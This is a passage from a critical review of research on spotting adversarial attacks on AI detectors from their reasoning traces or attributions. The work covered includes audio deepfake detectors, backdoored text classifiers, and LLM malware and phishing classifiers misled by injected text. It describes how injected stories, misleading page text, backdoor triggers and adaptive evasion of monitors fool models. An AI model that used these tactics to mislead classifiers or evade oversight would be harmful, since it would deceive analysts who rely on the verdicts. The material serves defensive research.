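| Qwen2-Audio | 45.7% | −8.2 | 31.5% | −7.3 |
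| Phi-4 | 46.1% | −13.1 | 52.6% | −20.5 |
| Gemma | 49.1% | −27.4 | 82.8% | +22.9 |
| Granite | 49.7% | −14.6 | 51.8% | −18.4 |

Phi-4 and Granite lost more coherence under linguistic attacks than under acoustic ones. The average drop across all five models under linguistic attacks is small mainly because Gemma's coherence rose by 22.9 points. The other four, including Audio Flamingo 3, dropped by about 11 points on average. So the idea that linguistic attacks leave the reasoning undisturbed fits Gemma much better than Phi-4 or Granite.

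Gemma also produced the most striking single result, on an American female voice. Linguistic attacks succeeded 100% of the time, with coherence of 95.3% and dissonance of 4.7%. The model labelled every attacked clip "real" and gave reasons that nearly always supported the label. The January version describes this as the model hallucinating a consistent justification, with dissonance collapsing under the attack.

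The clean figures suggest another explanation. Before the attack, dissonance for this voice was already 4.3%, so it didn't collapse. Coherence was 50.0%, and Gemma labelled only 54.4% of the clips correctly. If these figures all cover the same clips, the equation above implies that only about 12% of Gemma's comments supported the verdict when it correctly answered "fake". In other words, Gemma described this synthetic voice as human from the start, and its label sometimes disagreed. The attack removed the disagreement by changing the label to match the description. (At 100% success every verdict is wrong, so coherence and dissonance have to add up to 100%, as they do here.)

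This case shows a limit of searching for contradictions. For this voice, they appeared mostly alongside correct verdicts and disappeared when the verdicts became wrong.

Acoustic attacks succeeded more often when the models were asked to explain their verdicts. Across the four models in the table, the average success rate was 35.6% when they gave only a label and 47.7% when they also gave reasons, and the rate was higher with reasoning for every model. Linguistic attacks succeeded less often with reasoning, according to the later version's tables, where the average fell from 71.7% to 61.7%, though the text of that version is inconsistent about the direction.

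### Comparing attacked errors with ordinary errors

Dissonance is the measure most relevant to a compromised verdict because it covers only traces that accompany errors. Nguyen and colleagues call high dissonance under acoustic attack a "silent alarm", meaning that the trace still includes descriptions of anomalies even though the label is wrong. They also write in their abstract that diagnostic value persists. The evidence for this is dissonance itself and a classifier, trained on features of the traces, that detects attacked recordings.

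A high level of dissonance after an attack isn't enough to show that the attack caused it. If a model contradicts itself just as often when it misjudges an ordinary recording, the contradiction may still reveal an error, but it says little about interference. The relevant comparison is between errors on attacked recordings and errors on clean ones. These are the figures for acoustic attacks:

| Model | Dissonance in clean errors | Dissonance in attacked errors | Shift |
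|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 16.0% | 21.3% | +5.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.0% | 29.2% | −16.8 |
| Phi-4 | 16.7% | 36.1% | +19.4 |
| Gemma | 83.4% | 67.9% | −15.5 |
| Granite | 17.2% | 27.8% | +10.6 |
| Average | 35.9% | 36.5% | +0.6 |

Dissonance rose in three models and fell in two, and the average barely changed. The later version's introduction cites Phi-4's 19.4-point increase as an example of what acoustic attacks do, but that is the largest increase in the table.

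The January version's most dramatic example has the same problem. Gemma's dissonance was 78.2% under attacks on volume and echo, which that version presents as massive internal conflict triggered by the attack. But dissonance was already 85.8% in the corresponding clean errors, so Gemma's reasoning contradicted its wrong verdicts slightly less often under attack.

Phi-4 is the best evidence that dissonance can serve as an alarm. Its dissonance rose from 15.9% to 41.3% with background noise, and from 17.9% to 40.1% with changes to volume and echo. Granite showed smaller increases under the same two kinds of attack, but almost none when the timing changed (18.5% to 18.6%). For these models, the attacks do seem to make the reasoning conflict with the label more often. Even so, about 64% of Phi-4's comments beside a wrong verdict supported it, so a typical trace would contain more support for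 the error than opposition to it.

The clean and attacked errors also come from different recordings, because many attacked errors are recordings that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Qwen2-Audio was right on 97.1% of the clean recordings in this test, so its clean dissonance of 46.0% is based on only the remaining 2.9%. This makes its apparent fall of 16.8 points uncertain and, to a lesser degree, the other models' increases. A better test would follow the same recordings through the attack and compare those whose verdict changed with those whose verdict did not.

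Linguistic attacks lowered average dissonance, but by less than the 4.03 points reported in the paper's text. The values in its table give an average fall of about 1.9 points. Leaving out Qwen2-Audio gives a fall of 4.04, which may explain the discrepancy. Qwen2-Audio is the only model whose dissonance rose, from 2.8% to 9.6%. Dissonance fell by 12.2 points in Granite and by less than two in Phi-4 and Gemma.

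The January version also reports significantly higher dissonance under acoustic attacks than under linguistic ones (p < 0.001). Most of that difference existed before the attacks. For the four models in that version, average dissonance on clean errors was already 40.8% in the acoustic tests and 18.0% in the linguistic ones, compared with 40.3% and 16.0% after the attacks. The two tests use different recordings, and only the acoustic test includes genuine voices, so the gap may be due more to the material than to the attacks.

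No single aspect of speech stands out as a warning sign. In the January version's pooled results for both families of attack, average coherence falls by 8 to 12 points for each of the six aspects. Average dissonance rises slightly for liveliness and falls slightly for the other five. The researchers single out recording quality as the most sensitive indicator, citing a rise in Phi-4's dissonance from 30.2% to 38.6%. But Phi-4's comments on liveliness and prosody shifted more, by 12.5 and 10.4 points.

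### Can the models hear what they describe?

A contradiction between the reasons and the label is most useful when the reasons are accurate. High dissonance can't confirm that they are, because the reader model never compares a comment with the recording. A model that wrote random remarks would also produce plenty of dissonance. The January version nevertheless states that high dissonance confirms that the reasoning correctly perceives anomalies in the sound.

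The later version tests the models' audio perception separately, using 2,621 clips from two existing collections that experts had annotated. The questions cover features such as pitch, pauses, accent and audio quality. Qwen2-Audio had the highest mean score, 49.40%, before tuning, and scored 49.3% afterwards. Across the five models, the average was lowest for speed, at 40.54%, and highest for liveliness, at 54.24%. Perception scores were 1.67 points lower on average after the models were tuned to write reasons, but this difference might be due to chance (p = 0.07).

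Some of the questions, such as identifying an accent, have more than two possible answers, so 49% can be better than guessing. The clips also come from general speech tests, not from ASVspoof, so the scores don't measure the accuracy of any particular comment in a trace. But they do make it risky for a forensic analyst to rely on a comment like "no audible breathing" without listening to the audio.

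It is also unclear whether better perception of the audio leads to better verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues found that models with higher perception scores for liveliness tended to be more accurate when they gave reasons (r = 0.827, p = 0.084), but that models with higher scores for disfluency tended to be less accurate (r = −0.945, p = 0.015). Each correlation uses only five models. With six aspects tested, the usual correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.008, which neither result meets.

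*Towards Explicit Acoustic Evidence Perception in Audio LLMs for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) also identifies access to acoustic evidence as a weakness. It argues that audio language models tuned only on recordings tend to rely on what the speech means and learn shortcuts, even though the sound contains enough information to detect a fake. It proposes directing the model towards fine acoustic detail. If this explanation is correct, it could help explain why changing the wording affects a model that is supposed to be judging a voice.

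Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought*, try to base the reasoning on acoustic features, including prosodic and spectral ones. An analyst could check a measured pitch range against the recording more easily than a remark that the delivery sounds flat. An attack could distort the measurement, but the trace would still contain a specific claim that others could test.

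### What changed between the two versions

The January version tested four models, not including Audio Flamingo 3. Its title stated the main claim, that reasoning acts as a "shield" for some models and a "tax" on others. The later title, *SARA: Stress Test Reasoning in Audio Deepfake Detection*, includes neither term.

The January version puts Qwen2-Audio and Granite in the shield group because reasoning lowered the success of attacks on them (p = 0.0027 for the two together). Phi-4 is in the tax group because attacks on it succeeded more often when it reasoned, by 21.4 points. Gemma showed a similar increase that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers attributed the split to acoustic grounding. They proposed that reasoning helps a model check subtle anomalies if it processes audio well, but produces unfounded justifications if it doesn't.

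The tables support the split only for linguistic attacks. Reasoning lowered the success rate of these attacks from 82.8% to 31.5% for Qwen2-Audio and from 94.3% to 51.8% for Granite. It raised the success rate of acoustic attacks from 36.6% to 45.7% for Qwen2-Audio and from 34.4% to 49.7% for Granite. If the models were using their reasoning to cross-check the sound, it would presumably help against attacks that distort the sound.

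Some of the linguistic comparison also rests on very low accuracy before the attack. Without reasoning, Granite correctly labelled only 0.5% of the unaltered clips of the American female voice, so the reported attack success rate of 100% covers only those few clips. With reasoning, it correctly labelled 97.4% of the unaltered clips. This improvement suggests that the tuned label-only model handled an unfamiliar voice badly. It doesn't measure resistance to manipulation, because it occurred before any attack.

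The way the study measured hearing changed more than any other part. In January, Nguyen and colleagues used 100 clips, chosen by whether attacks on Qwen2-Audio had succeeded. Gemini Pro wrote the questions, and three commercial models voted on the correct answers. The later version used the much larger set of expert-annotated clips instead. In the January version, Nguyen and colleagues had described the shield group as having strong acoustic grounding. On the later test, Qwen2-Audio scored highest of the five but still got about half of the questions wrong, so the proposed explanation has little support.

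### Beyond the first dataset

The later version repeats the attacks on a second synthetic dataset with four models. One model, Gemma, is an exception to the stated pattern that acoustic attacks reduce coherence. Its coherence rose by 27.9 points under these attacks, whereas it had fallen by 27.4 on ASVspoof 2019. Linguistic attacks succeeded less often than acoustic ones for three of the four models, although on the first dataset they had succeeded more often on average.

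Gemma's reversal between the two datasets makes a change in coherence hard to interpret. An analyst who learned from the first dataset that noise makes Gemma contradict itself would have looked for the wrong sign in the second. Analysts would have to set the alarm threshold separately for each model, and probably for each source of recordings.

The models also generalise poorly without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on In The Wild, a collection of recordings made outside the laboratory. When the models gave reasoning, their accuracy ranged from 37.2% for Qwen2-Audio to 55.4% for Gemma, which scored 84.5% when it gave only a label. On ASVspoof 2021, a successor to the training benchmark, reasoning reduced Gemma's accuracy from 98.0% to 64.2%, while the other four models stayed above 92%.

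All of these experiments use English speech, and the researchers note that larger models might reason better than the mid-sized ones they had the resources to run. They report accuracy but not dissonance for the recordings from outside the laboratory. Wrong verdicts are common on these recordings even without an attack, and nobody has yet shown whether the accompanying traces differ from those an attack produces.

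## Detecting an attack from the explanation alone

A contradiction between trace and verdict is only one pattern that could reveal an attack. A separate classifier can instead learn from examples which traces tend to follow an attack, whether or not the attack succeeded. The January version of the audio study, *Analyzing Reasoning Shifts in Audio Deepfake Detection under Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen and Le, 2026), proposed treating contradiction as a warning sign. The later version, *SARA*, trained classifiers to separate attacked recordings from unattacked ones.

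### What the classifier receives

The researchers used 87,560 samples. For each one, the classifier receives the audio model's prediction score (its confidence in its verdict), a 1 or 0 for the coherence of each of the six comments, and some of the model's scores from the hearing test.

None of these features includes the wording of the trace. Comments about an abrupt hiss and a robotic tone get the same value if both point to "fake". Six yes-or-no values allow only 64 patterns for each verdict, so a classifier that read the sentences might find more. The results therefore apply to a short summary of the reasoning, combined with information from outside it.

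The best classifier was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Its F1 score was 77.59% overall, 87.10% on linguistic attacks and 76.97% on acoustic ones. The researchers also used logistic regression, a simpler model, and single out prosody in its results. Prosody had a marginal effect of 6.07 percentage points, which is the average shift in the estimated probability of an attack for a one-unit change in that feature.

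### How much better than a constant alarm?

A detector that flags every recording has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of recordings that somebody attacked. Its F1 score is therefore:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With an even split, this constant alarm scores 66.7%, as in the earlier malware example, so LightGBM would beat it by about 20 points on linguistic attacks and 10 on acoustic ones. But the researchers don't report p, and the constant alarm's score rises with p. The table shows the value of p at which the constant alarm would match LightGBM.

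| Attacks | LightGBM's F1 | Attacked share at which a constant alarm matches it | Lowest precision of any classifier tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 77.59% | 63.4% | 65.2% |
| Linguistic | 87.10% | 77.1% | 81.6% |
| Acoustic | 76.97% | 62.6% | 62.1% |

The last column gives a rough upper limit for p, because a classifier that does better than chance has a precision above the attacked share. For acoustic attacks this limit is just below the break-even point, so LightGBM beat the constant alarm, though possibly by less than half a point. For linguistic attacks, and for both kinds together, the limit is too high to show whether LightGBM beat the constant alarm.

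For linguistic attacks, the regression results put an upper limit on p, the share of samples that were attacked. In a logistic regression, a feature's average marginal effect equals its coefficient times the average of q(1 − q), where q is the estimated probability of an attack for each sample. That average can't exceed p(1 − p). It is about 0.174 in the published figures if the marginal effects are averages over the samples, as they usually are, so p is at most about 78%. If the regression learned anything, p is lower than that. So LightGBM probably beat a constant alarm on linguistic attacks, but by an unknown amount.

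If half the samples were attacked, LightGBM's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the unattacked samples in the linguistic test and 31% in the acoustic one. Either rate would be a problem wherever attacks are rare.

The classifier also transferred badly. Its F1 score fell to 53.65% on traces from another synthetic source. Labeling every sample as attacked would have scored higher if more than about 37% of them were.

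### Does the signal come from the reasoning?

The prediction score, which comes from the verdict, has the largest coefficient overall. Its marginal effect is 23.8 points for linguistic attacks and −16.4 points for acoustic ones, so a high score is evidence of rewording and against added noise.

The coherence features have smaller effects, assuming that all the features share a scale. For linguistic attacks, prosody has the largest effect, at 4.0 points, and three of the six coherence features have no statistically detectable effect. For acoustic attacks, all six effects are in the same direction but total only about 11 points. These effects are still some evidence that the reasons add information, because the regression already accounts for the prediction score.

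The perception scores raise a different problem. They are averages over a whole test, so each model has only one score per aspect of speech. Qwen2-Audio's speed score, for example, is the same for every recording, attacked or not. With only five models, these scores mainly identify the model. This is consistent with each regression listing only three of the six scores, since six scores that are constant within each model can't all be independent across five models.

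Knowing which model wrote the explanation can still help a classifier in two ways. If some models have a larger share of attacked samples than others, the model's identity predicts the label by itself, which is an artefact of the data. The second way is legitimate, because rewording raised Gemma's coherence and lowered Phi-4's, so a classifier should use different rules for the two. Neither supports the explanation in *SARA* that rewording alters the model's perception of tempo and prosody, because the perception scores come from other, unattacked clips.

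Researchers could isolate the contribution of the reasoning with an ablation, which means removing features and retraining the classifier, but the researchers here report no such test. They could first train the classifier on the verdict, the prediction score and the model's name, then add the coherence features and measure the improvement. As a control, they could swap traces at random between samples with the same model and verdict, which should remove any improvement that comes from the reasons. The original and altered versions of a recording would both have to be in the training data or both in the test data, because otherwise the classifier could learn to recognise particular recordings.

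### Why reworded speech was easier to catch

The classifier detected linguistic attacks better than acoustic attacks, even though linguistic attacks disturbed coherence less. If contradictions in the reasoning were the main signal, the opposite result would be more likely.

The verdict may explain much of this. Every clip in the linguistic test is synthetic, so a "real" verdict is always an error, and such errors are much more common after an attack. Going by the published accuracy and attack success rates, the models answered "real" for about 14% of the original clips and 63% of the reworded ones, averaged over the five models and four voices. If the unattacked samples are those original clips, and there are as many of them as attacked samples, a rule that flags an attack whenever the verdict is "real" would have a precision of about 82%, a recall of 63% and an F1 score of 71%, without using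 any of the reasoning. Logistic regression, using all its features, reached 83%, 67% and 74%.

LightGBM did considerably better than this rule, with a recall of 92.6% at about the same precision, so it used something besides the label. It could have used the reasons, the exact prediction score or the identity of the model. The score is informative because the attack searches for the wording that makes the detector rate a clip as most genuine, so even an attack that fails to change the label may leave an unusual score.

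The acoustic test offers no such shortcut, because it includes human voices and an attack can push the verdict in either direction.

The reworded clips may also differ in sound. The researchers synthesised them with Kokoro, a much newer system than those in ASVspoof 2019, and don't specify which unattacked recordings they used for comparison. If these included clips from ASVspoof, the classifier could have learned to recognise Kokoro's voices. If they were Kokoro clips too, the new wording could still change the rhythm and stress. In the study that introduced the attack, Nguyen and colleagues replaced one random word with a synonym in each of 1,439 scripts, without searching for wording that would fool the detector. Even this led one detector to misjudge up to 5.7% of the clips. Randomly reworded speech would be a good control, because an attack detector shouldn't flag it.

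### What should count as unattacked?

The choice of harmless recordings can change the result completely. *Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026), a project report on two conventional audio detectors, describes monitors that read the detectors' internal activity instead of written reasons. The attacks were small, calculated alterations that changed the verdict on 91.9% of attacked clips, while random noise of the same energy changed it on 0.09%.

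For a detector called AASIST, the best monitor had an AUC of 0.987 (guessing gives 0.5) in distinguishing attacked clips from untouched ones. Its AUC fell to 0.851 when it had to distinguish attacked clips from those with harmless changes, such as added noise or MP3 compression. With a threshold chosen on untouched audio, the monitor raised false alarms on 73% of these harmlessly altered clips. With the threshold reset to allow 5% false alarms, it caught about 61% of attacks.

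The monitor for the other detector, SSL-AASIST, did worse than the first detector's against untouched audio (0.823) but better against harmlessly altered audio (0.920), so reporting only the easier comparison would have favored the wrong system.

*SARA* counts random noise as an attack, whereas Gavin_Lee used it as the harmless control. A classifier that flags recordings with added noise may be detecting only that the audio has been processed, which is also true of most phone calls. To show that a trace reveals an attack, researchers would need to compare it with traces for ordinary bad recordings.

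### Comparing the reasons with the input

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, compared a short explanation with the input, which a coherence score does not use. They studied language models that classify text, for example by labeling film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker had poisoned the training data to install a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen label when the text contains a hidden trigger.

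Their main test, Groundedness Drift, asks the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons. It then measures how much of the summary's vocabulary appears in the text and how closely the summary resembles any one clause. The score is:

Drift = 1 − the larger of the two similarities

Suppose a review calls a film dull and overlong but contains a trigger that makes the model label it "positive". A summary that praised the acting would share few words with the review, so its drift would be high. A summary that called the film dull would have low drift, even though it would contradict the label.

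The alarm threshold comes from 256 clean texts and is set separately for each label, so a summary that accompanies "positive" is compared only with summaries of clean texts that the model also labelled "positive". This is close to the comparison that *SARA* lacks, because the label itself can't trigger the alarm.

Liu and Zou tested two models of about seven billion parameters each on five datasets and four kinds of backdoor. In every case, their score ranked attacked texts above clean ones more accurately than the other detectors did. It also let fewer attacks through when each detector was set to wrongly reject about 5% of clean texts. One of those detectors checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, much as coherence does, so for these attacks, comparing the reasoning with the input worked better than comparing it with the verdict.

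Those attackers had trained the model to give a false label but had not touched its explanations. Liu and Zou also tested attackers who trained the explanation to look grounded, which made the attack harder to detect from the explanation. To counter this, Liu and Zou asked the model for exact quotations, then checked whether it gave the same label when it saw only the quoted passages, the text without them, or separate parts of the text. These checks recovered some of the lost signal, but not all of it.

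A detector can reliably flag an attack without providing a reliable way to correct the answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested an automatic repair for models under adversarial pressure. When a judge found that the trace supported one option and the answer gave another, the model wrote a new answer to match the trace. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, this harmed 35% of the cases in which it was triggered and corrected 19%. On another multiple-choice set, it harmed 56% and corrected 13%. The judge was usually right about the disagreement, but the trace mentioned both the correct option and the attacker's, and the new answer adopted the attacker's option about as often as the correct one. These results favour having a detector send flagged cases to a person rather than switch the label automatically.

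### Signals that nobody wrote down

An alarm can also use model outputs that contain no written reasons. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used CLIP-style models, which score how well an image matches a text. They scored each image against 70 general prompts about broad categories such as animals, vehicles and food. They then condensed the scores into 43 numbers, including how much the scores change when the image is slightly blurred or shifted, and trained a small classifier on these numbers.

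When the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its AUC ranged from 0.910 to 0.9995 across three image datasets and three models. When it was trained on only one kind of attack, it still scored at least 0.901 on four others. AUC doesn't depend on the share of attacked images, so a classifier can't score well by flagging every image.

The researchers also compare the response profile with a detector that uses only the model's confidence, a comparison missing from *SARA*. Confidence alone did much worse in many tests. Against one attack on the STL-10 image set, its AUC was between 0.58 and 0.74, while the response profile scored at least 0.975. But on Tiny-ImageNet, confidence alone had the higher AUC in six of 15 comparisons, once by 0.995 to 0.917.

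In their ablation on one dataset, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the basic category scores caught 74.1% of attacks. Adding the features that measure stability under slight changes raised this to 88.3%, and the full set caught 92.9%. Stability might be worth testing for written reasons too. A detector could be run on several slightly altered copies of a recording to check whether its comments on breathing or pitch stay the same. This would take longer, since the full image detector took about five times as long as the confidence check.

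The response profile is a set of measurements on the image and is never part of the model's stated reasons for its verdict. Its success shows that a model can contain evidence of an attack that is not visible in its label. It does not show whether that evidence would appear in the model's explanation.

### Attributions as an alarm

The idea of detecting attacks from explanations predates written reasoning by models. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) computed SHAP values for the internal layers of image classifiers and trained a second network to recognise the patterns that attacks produce. SHAP is a post-hoc attribution method that divides the credit for an output among its contributors. An altered image may receive the same label as an ordinary one, but the classifier may have relied on an unusual combination of internal features. On two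 standard sets of small images, the second network detected attacks with high accuracy, including attacks made with different methods.

This approach depends on attackers leaving the attribution alone, but other researchers were already showing that attackers could change it too. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) traces this line of work to 2019, when Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues used alterations too small to see to change attribution maps without changing the prediction. A year later, Slack and colleagues showed that someone who controls the model can make SHAP display almost any explanation. Given these results, the accuracy of Fidel and colleagues' detector against ordinary attacks can't settle whether it is secure, though the results don't show that it fails.

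A detector therefore needs a test against an attacker who knows about it and tries to avoid it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran such a test by generating new attacks against each detector. Averaged over three kinds of attack, the response profile's AUC was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10, down from about 0.99 on both datasets for attacks that ignored the detector. The profile still beat four detectors based on distances inside the model, which averaged between 0.648 and 0.752 across the two datasets.

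Gavin_Lee found a larger drop in audio, where an attacker who knew about the internal monitor could push its AUC below 0.5. The monitor then scored attacked clips as more normal than harmless ones. But evading the monitor made the attack much harder, so Lee argues that a monitor can be worth keeping even if a determined attacker can evade it.

*SARA* has nothing comparable for its classifier, since none of its attacks was designed to evade it. An attacker who also wanted to evade the classifier could choose, from the wordings that produce "real", one for which the six comments agree with the label and the prediction score is ordinary. Even without such selection, Gemma's comments on the American female voice agreed with the wrong label almost every time.

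### Changing the explanation and keeping the verdict

Two experiments from 2026 reverse the usual attack by distorting the attribution and leaving the prediction in place.

Babadi and Karimipour attacked three versions of CLIP with images that shifted the models' heat maps but barely changed their predictions. In one example, the model still recognised a bench, but its heat map moved from the bench towards the background. Across the main tests, no label's probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. To measure the shift, they compared the most highlighted regions before and after the attack, dividing the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered together. This overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k.

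These figures show a partial shift. Because the two regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means that they share two-thirds of their area. The maps kept roughly 62% to 71% of their most highlighted patches on ImageNet and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k. A shift of this size is enough to mislead somebody about a detail of an image, but it falls short of the "arbitrary" manipulation that the researchers describe in their conclusion. Their ablation is also puzzling. They write that the part of the attack aimed at the heat map drives the shift, but in their figures the map moved most when they left that part out.

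*The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports an attack on the heat maps of three detectors, using 100 recordings from a collection of real and synthetic songs. The attack distorted the maps and made them more diffuse without changing the predicted label. Software that estimates how people perceive sound rated the altered recordings as close to the originals, with median scores above 4.1 out of 5 on one scale, but the researchers did not play them to listeners.

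Of the three detectors, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer was the easiest to manipulate and SpecTTTra, which tracks patterns over longer stretches of time, was the hardest. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than quiet classical or acoustic pieces, where added noise is harder to hide. Kitłowski and colleagues publish these rankings but not how far the maps moved on average, so their claim that the change was substantial is hard to assess.

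### From heat maps to written reasons

An attribution is computed after the prediction, so it can't influence the verdict, and tiny changes in the input can alter the attribution smoothly. A written trace consists of words, and a small change in the recording may not change any of them. If the model also relies on the trace to reach its verdict, an attacker can't alter the two independently. The attribution experiments therefore don't show how easy it would be to change a detector's comments on breathing or pitch.

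To avoid an alarm, an attacker has to change the verdict while keeping the explanation normal, whereas the heat-map experiments keep the verdict fixed and change the explanation. Both require changing one without the other, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. The closest evidence for text comes from the backdoored classifiers, where an attacker weakened the alarm by training the labels and explanations together. That attacker could alter the model, which someone who submits a recording usually can't do.

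The reverse attack could still do harm if an alarm depended on the explanation. Someone trying to discredit a genuine recording could try to make the detector's comments look abnormal while its verdict remained "real", so that the alarm would flag a correct verdict as suspect. Testing for this would require attacking an audio detector's written comments while keeping its label fixed, which neither heat-map study attempted.

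## Malware, phishing and images: what the trace says after a successful attack

Noise added to a recording damages the evidence the detector receives. An attacker who writes malware or a phishing page can instead include written arguments for the wrong verdict.

### Malware with an innocent explanation

Choi and colleagues tested such an attack on 50 malicious Windows programs and 40 malicious Linux programs. Each altered file contained a false story that it was a legitimate security product, but the program's behaviour stayed the same. A language model read a summary of the file and returned a verdict ("malicious", "suspicious", "benign" or "unknown"), a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a short trace.

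Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 unaltered Windows programs as malicious. The table shows how three models classified the altered versions of those 35 programs.

| Model | Malicious | Suspicious or unknown | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

GPT and Claude didn't clear any of the programs, but they gave 71.4% and 42.9% of them, respectively, a label below "malicious". Analysts usually start with the files marked malicious, so files with a lower label wait longer. These percentages may overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers chose the 35 programs using Gemini's original verdicts, not each model's own. GPT had already labelled at least nine of the study's unaltered programs suspicious.

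A cruder attack, which put direct commands to Gemini in the file instead of a story, changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

The story worked even though the signs of malicious behaviour, such as functions for capturing the screen or reading the clipboard, were still in the summary that the model received. In the traces that Choi and colleagues describe, the model interprets this behaviour as normal for a security product. Such a trace would probably pass a check for contradictions, as in the earlier keystroke example. A trace that names the suspicious functions could still help an analyst, because that part is true, but the analyst would have to reject the explanation that comes with it. The researchers don't report how many of the 30 traces named these functions.

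The story also has to fit the program. On the Linux programs, Gemini changed 16 of 40 verdicts from malicious to benign, while GPT lowered one and Claude three. Choi and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to a poorer fit. The Linux samples looked more like botnet software, which takes over internet-connected devices, and a security product has less reason to do that.

### When the story failed

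Claude's traces contain the clearest warnings in the study. When Claude kept the verdict "malicious", it reasoned in its trace that the story itself was suspicious, because legitimate products rarely include text defending them to code analysts. It also compared the program's functions with those the named product should have.

A reader of such a trace learns that somebody probably tampered with the file, which the label alone doesn't show. But these warnings accompanied correct verdicts. A warning would have been most valuable when Gemini's verdict was wrong, and in those traces Gemini accepted the story. Choi and colleagues don't report whether Claude gave the same warning for the 15 programs it labelled only suspicious.

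Some of the attack's effect appeared only in the confidence scores. GPT's confidence fell by 0.074 for the ten programs it labelled malicious both before and after the alteration (p = 0.001), and by 0.068 for the nine that stayed suspicious (p = 0.010). Claude's fell by 0.019 for the 20 programs it still called malicious (p = 0.021), and Gemini's didn't change for the four it still called malicious. An analyst couldn't use such a drop to detect an attack, because measuring it requires the original file and the attacker submits only the altered one.

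### Separating facts from claims

In a further test, Choi and colleagues changed Gemini's instructions to warn that text inside a file may come from an attacker and that a program's claims about itself need to be verified. Gemini then called 15 of the 35 programs benign (42.9%), down from 29 (82.9%). The warning did not worsen the verdict on any program.

Even with the warning, Gemini judged 15 malicious programs benign. The study included no harmless programs, so it can't show how often the warning would lead Gemini to reject a genuine security product, whose files contain truthful statements of the same kind.

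The researchers conclude that prompting is not enough and propose provenance checks, in which software outside the language model verifies where a file came from. For a Windows program, this software could check the digital signature and compare the publisher it identifies with the company named in the file. It could also compare the file's size and version with records of the real product. The model would then receive each claim marked as verified, contradicted or unresolved.

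With these checks, the model could write that the file claims to be a security product but has no valid signature, rather than stating that it is one. An analyst can act on the missing signature even if the verdict is wrong. The checks have limits, since many harmless programs are unsigned and criminals sometimes sign malware with stolen keys. Choi and colleagues haven't tested the full arrangement.

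The sample is also small, at 35 programs, so zero benign verdicts is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% at 95% confidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so the comparison is weak evidence of how their current models would respond.

### Phishing pages and broken output

A phishing detector faces the same problem in a stronger form, because the attacker writes the whole web page. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, gave four models 2,000 fake login pages that imitated ten well-known brands and contained added text meant to mislead the detector. Every model recognised every page as phishing in each of five trials without the added text, but with it the attack success rate ranged from 39.9% for GPT-5 to 84.7% for Llama 4 Maverick.

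For this rate, the researchers counted any answer other than a valid "phishing" label as a success for the attacker, including refusals and malformed output that software couldn't read. Such failures disrupt an automatic system, but it can easily detect them and send those pages to a person. A false "not phishing" verdict is harder to catch because it looks like any other answer. Because the overall rate combines both kinds of failure, it doesn't show how often the attack produced a wrong verdict that nobody would notice.

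In one of three published responses from GPT-5, the model calls a phishing page harmless because the page describes itself as an academic experiment. The model notes that the web address has nothing to do with the brand, a common sign of phishing, but accepts that the address is a dummy. In another response, it treats the page as safe because of a "debug/testing note". Both explanations support the wrong label, but they also show that the model relied on the page's own claims. A reader who remembers that the attacker controls the page has good reason to distrust those verdicts.

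The remaining response failed visibly because the model, answering in the voice of a police dog, wrote "Woof" where the software needed true or false. In its explanation, the model still noted that the page copied Microsoft's branding on an unrelated domain, and it ended with "high phish odor". The trace therefore contained the right answer even though the label was unusable. Koide and colleagues report that several responses were like this, but they don't give a count.

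Their defence combines a warning about untrusted page text, a list of each brand's genuine domains, and a check that the output has the required form. It lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 0.3% for GPT-5, but only from 84.7% to 61.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. On 225 altered copies of real phishing pages, the rate for GPT-5 fell from 52.0% to 8.9%. The domain list is a provenance check, because it lets the model compare a page's claim with a record that the attacker can't edit. The three measures were tested together, so we can't tell from these results how much the list contributed.

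Koide and colleagues also tested 250 harmless websites, whereas the malware study had no comparable test. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 1.6% of them with only a minimal prompt and 1.2% with the defence. For Gemma 3, the rate rose from 6.5% to 25.2%, so a model that handles the warning badly can flag more harmless sites.

### Explanations of ordinary phishing errors

As with the audio detectors, errors under attack need to be compared with ordinary errors. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested six language models on 19,131 real phishing sites that nobody had altered to fool the models. The models could answer "phishing", "benign" or "uncertain".

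GPT-4.1 wrongly called 0.95% of the sites benign, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.84%. The researchers randomly sampled 100 explanations for each kind of wrong or uncertain answer and used Gemini to sort the reasons into categories. An explanation could fall into more than one.

| Model and answer | No signs of phishing | Suspicious web address | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, "benign" | 100 | 3 | 0 |
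| Gemini, "benign" | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT, "uncertain" | 13 | 61 | 93 |
| Gemini, "uncertain" | 4 | 54 | 100 |

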